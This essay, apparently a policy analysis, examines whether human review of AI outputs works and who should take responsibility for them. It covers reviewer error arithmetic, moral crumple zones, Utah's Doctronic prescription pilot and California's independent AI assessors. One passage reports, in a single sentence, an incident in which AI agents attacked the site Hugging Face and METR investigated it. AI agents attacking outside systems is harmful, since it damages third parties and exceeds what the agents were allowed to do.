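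Reviewers may also bring their own biases. In a European Commission study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. On this evidence, a bank could not rely on its loan officers to filter out discrimination.

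Competence can also fade if people rely on the tool. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI for other colonoscopies. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so some other change at the centres may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a reviewer who was qualified when the hospital bought the system might be less able to correct it a year later.

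*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Working together tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on content creation. The combination did better than either alone where people had been more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI had been more accurate.

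That result is a problem for mandatory review, because an organisation is most likely to want a tool where it outperforms staff. But many of the experiments gave volunteers unfamiliar tasks, and not all of them asked people to act as reviewers. The experiments also measured average performance, whereas a law may require review to protect someone whose circumstances the system did not account for.

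### When review adds errors

A reviewer can correct an AI tool's mistakes and also change outputs that were right. The invented figures below show why both rates matter.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors, correcting 6 and leaving 14. The reviewer also wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 980 correct outputs, which adds about 20 errors. The organisation now has about 34 errors instead of 20, and the review has taken 50 hours at three minutes an output.

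In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes, then:

share wrong after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

| Share of errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Errors left in 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 20 |
| 30% | 2% | 34 |
| 90% | 2% | 22 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 16 |
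| 90% | 0.2% | 4 |

A reviewer who wrongly changes 2 per cent of correct outputs would have to catch 98 per cent of the errors to remove as many errors as they introduce. If a weaker tool got 100 of the 1,000 outputs wrong, the original reviewer, working at the same rates, would reduce the errors to 88. Review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the tool improves, unless the reviewer improves too.

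Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. In the first example, the reviewer fixes 6 errors and creates about 20, so the review reduces harm if each fixed error is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as each new one. A hospital might accept that trade if the reviewer catches missed tumours and the new errors only lead to unnecessary follow-up scans.

Suppose the tool reports low confidence in 200 outputs, which include 15 of the 20 errors. The organisation could spend the same 50 hours reviewing only those outputs, at 15 minutes each. If the extra time lets the reviewer catch 80 per cent of the 15 errors, with the same 2 per cent rate of wrong changes, about 12 errors remain in total. But nobody would have looked at the other 800 outputs. Under the ICO's draft, those would still be automated decisions if they significantly affected people, so the organisation would have to offer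 the safeguards for them. That seems acceptable in return for greater accuracy, provided people can use the safeguards easily.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who adds little accuracy can still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

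One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' mistakes.

In a later case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with the family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was plainly at fault, but Uber had assigned her to watch a system that almost always works, a task at which people predictably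 fail. Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier.

The engagement partner only partly fits this description. Partners are well paid to take responsibility, can order more tests, and can refuse to sign. They may also have helped choose the tool. A junior auditor who has to clear 2,000 of the tool's warnings by Friday is more exposed to blame, because their initials will be on any warning they wrongly dismiss.

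An insurer's medical director is somewhere in between. A doctor who signs thousands of denials without reading them has done something wrong, even if the company designed the process. But punishing only the doctor would leave the process in place. In employment cases, SB 947 gives California's regulators a better option than pursuing the reviewer, because the employer must arrange the review and has the burden of proving compliance.

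A formal right to disagree may also give reviewers little control in practice. Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help, and staff could change the result. They did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to Jędrzej Niklas's 2019 account for AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group. The reasons included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. A manager who wants staff to override a tool has to protect those who do so in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

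### Designing review that works

Htin accepts most of this criticism but would keep human review and make its design part of the standard of care. Under his proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it gave someone a supervisory role without designing the work around human limitations. He suggests adding deliberate friction, such as asking judges to write down their reasoning before they see a risk score, and training staff on how the tool fails as well as how it normally works.

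Some experimental evidence supports delaying when reviewers see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people plan healthier meals with an AI's help. Participants followed wrong advice less often if they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than if they saw it immediately with an explanation. They also liked those designs least, which may explain why vendors seldom offer them.

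Human review can become less effective when rejecting a suggestion takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions about data in company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many review systems similarly allow approval with one click but require a written reason for an override. An organisation could require a short reason for both.

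Htin also recommends heatmaps to help reviewers assess an output. This recommendation looks weak, because heatmaps did not help clinicians much when Jabbour and colleagues gave them advice from a biased model. His better point is that clinicians cannot directly verify the output of tools that detect patterns no human eye can see. They would need other evidence, such as a biopsy.

Breast screening is the best example of a workflow that researchers have measured from start to finish. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women compared this with a system in which AI scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The AI system cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

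Gommers and colleagues reported the trial's main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, some of which the screening had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. This met the trial's criterion for the new system being no worse. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so its results don't measure how much the radiologists added. But a hospital that adopts the same workflow has far better grounds for signing its reports than one that only tells radiologists to stay alert.

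### What a regulator could measure

A regulator could ask deployers for evidence of this kind instead of a description of the reviewer's job. The most direct method is to plant known errors among the real outputs and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into baggage scans. The deployer must remove the planted errors before they affect anyone.

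The regulator would need enough planted errors to estimate how often reviewers catch them. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 54 per cent. If several reviewers together catch 60 of 200, the range for the group narrows to about 24 to 37 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real mistakes. An insurer that planted only claims for the wrong patient would learn little about whether its doctors notice an unusual but necessary test.

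Override rates are simple to collect but easy to misread. In the illustration, the poor reviewer changes 2.6 per cent of outputs, and a perfect reviewer would change 2 per cent. The regulator should therefore have an independent expert re-examine a sample of the overrides. Only 23 per cent of the poor reviewer's overrides would prove justified. An override rate of zero is more informative if tests show that the tool makes mistakes, because reviewers should have caught some of them.

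Time per case works best as a warning sign. No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but one who spends ten minutes may have left the file open during a phone call. An average can also hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each of five difficult cases and one second on each of the other 95 averages about a minute per case. A regulator should ask for the distribution of review times and for records of which documents the reviewer opened.

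If a regulator set a minimum review time, a company could meet it by disabling the approve button for three minutes. Tests with planted errors are harder to game, as long as the reviewers don't know which outputs contain them and the company doesn't choose them alone. The company could combine these tests with blind re-reviews, in which a second person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's answer. Re-reviews would also catch errors that nobody thought to plant, such as an employee's protected leave that appears in the personnel file but not on the timecards.

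## Could the developer or an outside assessor sign instead?

If an insurer's reviewers caught almost none of the errors planted to test them, patients would learn very little from their signatures. The insurer could redesign the review or look for a better signer. The two obvious candidates are the company that developed the AI system and an independent assessor who has tested it.

Ideally, a signer knows the system well, can prevent its errors, can pay for the harm those errors cause, and will be available to answer questions afterwards. The engagement partner meets the last three conditions fairly well, but knows far less about the contract tool than its vendor.

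### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, and many patients don't see an eye specialist in time. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the images. A staff member at a family doctor's practice photographs both the patient's eyes. Unless the pictures are too poor to judge, the software then outputs an instruction to refer the patient to a specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months.

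Most family doctors do not read retinal photographs, so they could not check that result. Michael Abràmoff, Danny Tobey and Danton Char argued in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020) that the developer should therefore be liable for it. Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company behind IDx-DR.

1. An assistive system advises a doctor who could have made the judgement alone, so the doctor remains responsible.
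2. An autonomous system makes the judgement itself, often for a doctor who lacks the expertise to make it.
3. It would be unfair to make that doctor pay for an error they could not have caught, and doctors would have good reason to avoid the system.
4. The developer designed and tested the system and decided what it was for, so the developer should be liable for its output when a practice uses it properly and for its approved purpose.

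A practice that used the system for something else would lose this protection. The American Medical Association took a similar view in 2019, adding that developers of autonomous systems should carry suitable liability insurance. Abràmoff's company carried such insurance.

Eye screening suits this arrangement because the developer can estimate what its errors will cost. In the main trial, which enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, the system detected 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have disease that severe, the system will miss about 13 of them. Suppose one miss in 100 leads to a claim costing $200,000. The expected cost is then $26,000 per 1,000 patients, or $26 each, which the developer can add to its price.

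Accepting liability could mean two things, though. The developer might agree only to take the doctor's place in a negligence claim. It could then argue that it did nothing wrong, because the FDA and every buyer knew that the system would miss about 13 per cent of cases. Or it might promise to compensate every patient whose disease the system missed, which would cost more but would spare patients from proving a fault in software they cannot inspect. Mansi and Riedl note that the FDA's approval of devices in its highest risk class could also protect their makers from some lawsuits. The FDA put IDx-DR in a lower class, so that protection probably doesn't apply to it.

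The arrangement would be harder to copy in auditing. A specialist can check whether a patient has eye disease, but an audit opinion depends on many kinds of evidence, and the law requires a qualified auditor to give it. The losses are also much larger and less predictable. A vendor with 50 customers that each pay $300,000 a year earns $15 million a year, so one $30 million settlement would use up two years' revenue. If the same flaw affected several audits, the vendor would probably go bankrupt before it paid everyone.

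A vendor could still sign for a narrower claim, such as that its tool finds at least 95 per cent of refund clauses in typed English contracts, and agree to pay a fixed sum if an independent test shows otherwise. The partner would remain responsible for the opinion but would have better grounds for relying on the tool, and the vendor would have a financial reason to test it properly.

### Utah's prescription pilot

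Utah has tried something closer to a developer's signature. In January 2026 it began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. State and federal laws do not allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). LaRocco and colleagues note that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

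The patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The system compares the prescription with pharmacy records and applies clinical guidelines. It then sends a renewal of up to 90 days to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances. It is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan.

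The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. The state's licensing division also agreed not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a clinician who never looked at it and whom the division will not discipline. A patient could still try to sue that clinician, because patients keep all their legal remedies and the agreement limits only what the division can do.

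According to Fortune (2026), Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but does not specify any insurance. IT Brief UK quotes co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying of possible harm to patients that "we will take the risk".

Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for prescription renewals. The waiver and cap could also undermine the company's insurance, since a liability policy normally pays only what the insured company legally owes. If a court enforced the $200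 cap, the insurer might owe almost nothing.

No court has decided whether a company in Doctronic's position takes on the responsibility of the doctor who would normally sign. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that this is mostly because nobody has asked a court to decide it.

### When a doctor must review the renewals

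The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it goes there. From then on they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. But Fortune and other outlets reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each drug category.

The difference is large because Doctronic's list of drugs has about nine categories. If 250 patients were spread evenly over them, doctors would see about 28 in each. Even if doctors found no errors among those 28, the true error rate for that category could be as high as 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 250 patients in each category, the upper limit would be about 1.2 per cent. Blood thinners are only a small part of the list, so under the written agreement the system could begin renewing them unsupervised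 after doctors had checked very few of those renewals.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and gives results for the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and referred 280 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 and wanted more information about the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and approved all but about 22. The doctors considered 87 of the 280 referrals overly cautious.

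Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases using information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed anything it failed to ask about. The second review may also have made the results look better than they were, because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had doubted. That review could raise the approval rate from 91 to 97 per cent but could not lower it. A fairer check would also have sent the second doctor a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. Utah has since begun an independent review.

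These figures are still more relevant than the 99.2 per cent agreement with doctors that Doctronic advertises. That figure came from 500 urgent-care cases that the company reviewed itself, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The figure refers to agreement on treatment plans; the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81 per cent of the same cases.

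About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

Doctronic may know less about a patient than the patient's own doctor does, even though it knows its system better than anyone. According to the state's memorandum, a prescription can remain active in pharmacy records after a hospital has stopped the drug, and doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full medical record. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or speak to a clinician. For some higher-risk drugs, including blood thinners, it proposed mandatory visits to a doctor. A developer that signs in the doctor's place needs much of the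 doctor's information as well as a good model.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in a letter that it learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that they asked the state to suspend the pilot. Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list.

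In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, including one in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. This time the company met the licensing board first, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. That seems an improvement, because someone outside the company can question how it judges its own results.

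### What an outside assessor could sign

Utah also announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). California has gone further by creating a legal framework for independent assessors, although it will take until 2028 to set up.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. No developer or deployer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the statute as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A vendor therefore has some reason to get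 an audit, although it would not make the vendor immune from liability.

CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, starting in 2028, of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Six technology companies also agreed to have outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

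An annual audit of a developer might establish that the company follows its own safety procedures. It would show little about the contract tool, even if the tool's vendor had built it on that developer's model, because the vendor wrote the prompts and chose the threshold. An assessor could test the tool and report how often it misses a refund clause, but that rate would not show whether the tool had missed one in a particular client's archive.

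Suppose an assessor correctly reports that the tool misses 2 per cent of bad contracts, and a client has 30 bad contracts. If the misses are independent, the chance that the tool finds all 30 is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 per cent. So there is about a 45 per cent chance that it misses at least one, even though the assessor's report is accurate.

Auditors face a similar gap when a client outsources its payroll. The payroll company hires its own auditor to report on its controls, and its customers' auditors can all use that report. One type of report covers only the design of the controls on a given date, while another also covers whether they worked over a period. The report usually lists the controls that each customer must operate itself, such as telling the payroll company when an employee leaves. The customer's auditor has to check those customer controls and remains responsible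 for the audit opinion.

An assessor could write the same kind of report about an AI tool. The report would give the version, the types of contract tested, the period covered and the error rates, and list what the user must do, such as confirming that the archive is complete. One thorough assessment could serve 200 audit firms, most of which could not afford to do their own. The partner would have to check that the client's contracts resemble the ones tested, but would no longer have to take the vendor's word for the results.

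### Who pays the assessor?

SB 813 lets assessors accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. An assessor who hopes to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

Company auditors have the same conflict of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then made independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, barred auditors from selling their audit clients many other services, and required the lead audit partner to step aside after five years. It also created a regulator, the PCAOB, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and is funded mainly by compulsory fees on public companies.

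The client still pays for the audit, and inspectors still find serious deficiencies. In 2023 the PCAOB estimated that in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected, the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. But without inspections, investors would not know about these failures. SB 813 requires its assessors to report on their methods every year, and the state must develop procedures for removing those with conflicts of interest or poor records. The bill does not require routine inspections of their work.

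A stronger remedy is to stop the assessed company from choosing its assessor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant hired and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the central fund may not explain the whole effect. California could still try the same combination with AI assessors.

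Assessors of AI may also depend on the developer for resources. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. An assessor that needs such credits may hesitate to offend the company that supplies them, and a related model may overlook the same things as the model under investigation. These risks don't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

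Financial auditors also depend on their clients for information, but UK law gives them a right to see the company's records and makes it a crime to mislead them. SB 813 gives assessors no comparable right, so a developer could refuse to hand over its incident logs. The assessor could then only decline to issue a report or issue one that discloses the refusal.

### Can an assessor judge a model it cannot explain?

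An independent assessor can test a claim about error rates even if it understands the neural network no better than the partner does. It can run tests the vendor has never seen and have independent experts mark the results, which the vendor cannot credibly do for itself. The assessor may also see failures at many customers, whereas the partner sees only a few clients.

The lack of agreed standards is a bigger obstacle. A financial auditor compares the accounts with published accounting rules, so "fairly presented" has a reasonably definite meaning. No equivalent rule sets how many refund clauses a contract tool may miss. If one assessor tests 50 simple contracts and another tests 2,000 difficult ones, both might describe the tool as reliable, and a vendor with a weak tool will hire the first. California's agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, with members including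 safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Until they finish, the usefulness of an assessor's report depends on how well it describes the tests.

### Who answers when several people sign?

The professional, the developer and the assessor each have something the others lack.

| | Professional | Developer | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the client or patient | Knows the system's design and data | Knows the test results |
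| Power to prevent errors | Can gather more evidence or refuse to sign | Can change the system | Can withhold a favourable report |
| Ability to pay | Usually insured | Varies, and contracts often cap it | SB 813 sets no insurance requirement |
| Can answer questions about | The decision | The system | The tests |

If all three sign, each could blame the others. When the $80 million contract is discovered, the partner might point to the assessor's report, the assessor might reply that it tested only standard contracts, and the vendor might cite the limit on liability in its terms. An investor could end up suing all three, though each did a plausible job.

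LaRocco and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to why the AI was uncertain. If the medical evidence supports several treatments and a clinician picks one, the clinician should be responsible for the choice. If the system had data on too few similar patients and acted anyway, the developer should be responsible, because it failed to set proper limits. This is sensible, but it requires a system that can distinguish and record the two kinds of uncertainty, and LaRocco and colleagues warn that language models tend to be overconfident.

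Financial auditing has two simpler ways to assign responsibility when different firms audit different subsidiaries of a large group of companies. Under US standards, the lead auditor may disclose in its report that another firm audited part of the group and how large that part was, so investors can see which firm is responsible for which part. International standards generally make the lead auditor solely responsible for the audit opinion, even if other firms did some of the work.

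The US method works because a subsidiary is a separate part of the group. Responsibility for a missed contract cannot be divided that way, because the vendor's model overlooked the clause, the assessor's tests included nothing like it, and the partner's team did not sample it. Sole responsibility suits this case better because the investor would have one party to question and sue. That party could recover part of the loss from the others if its contracts allowed it.

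The party with sole responsibility can sometimes be a firm rather than a professional. In an audit it should be the audit firm, which can gather more evidence and decline to give an opinion. In Utah, once doctors stop checking renewals before they go out, it should be Doctronic. The prescription should then name the company as the prescriber, so that a patient who has a bad reaction knows whom to ask about it.
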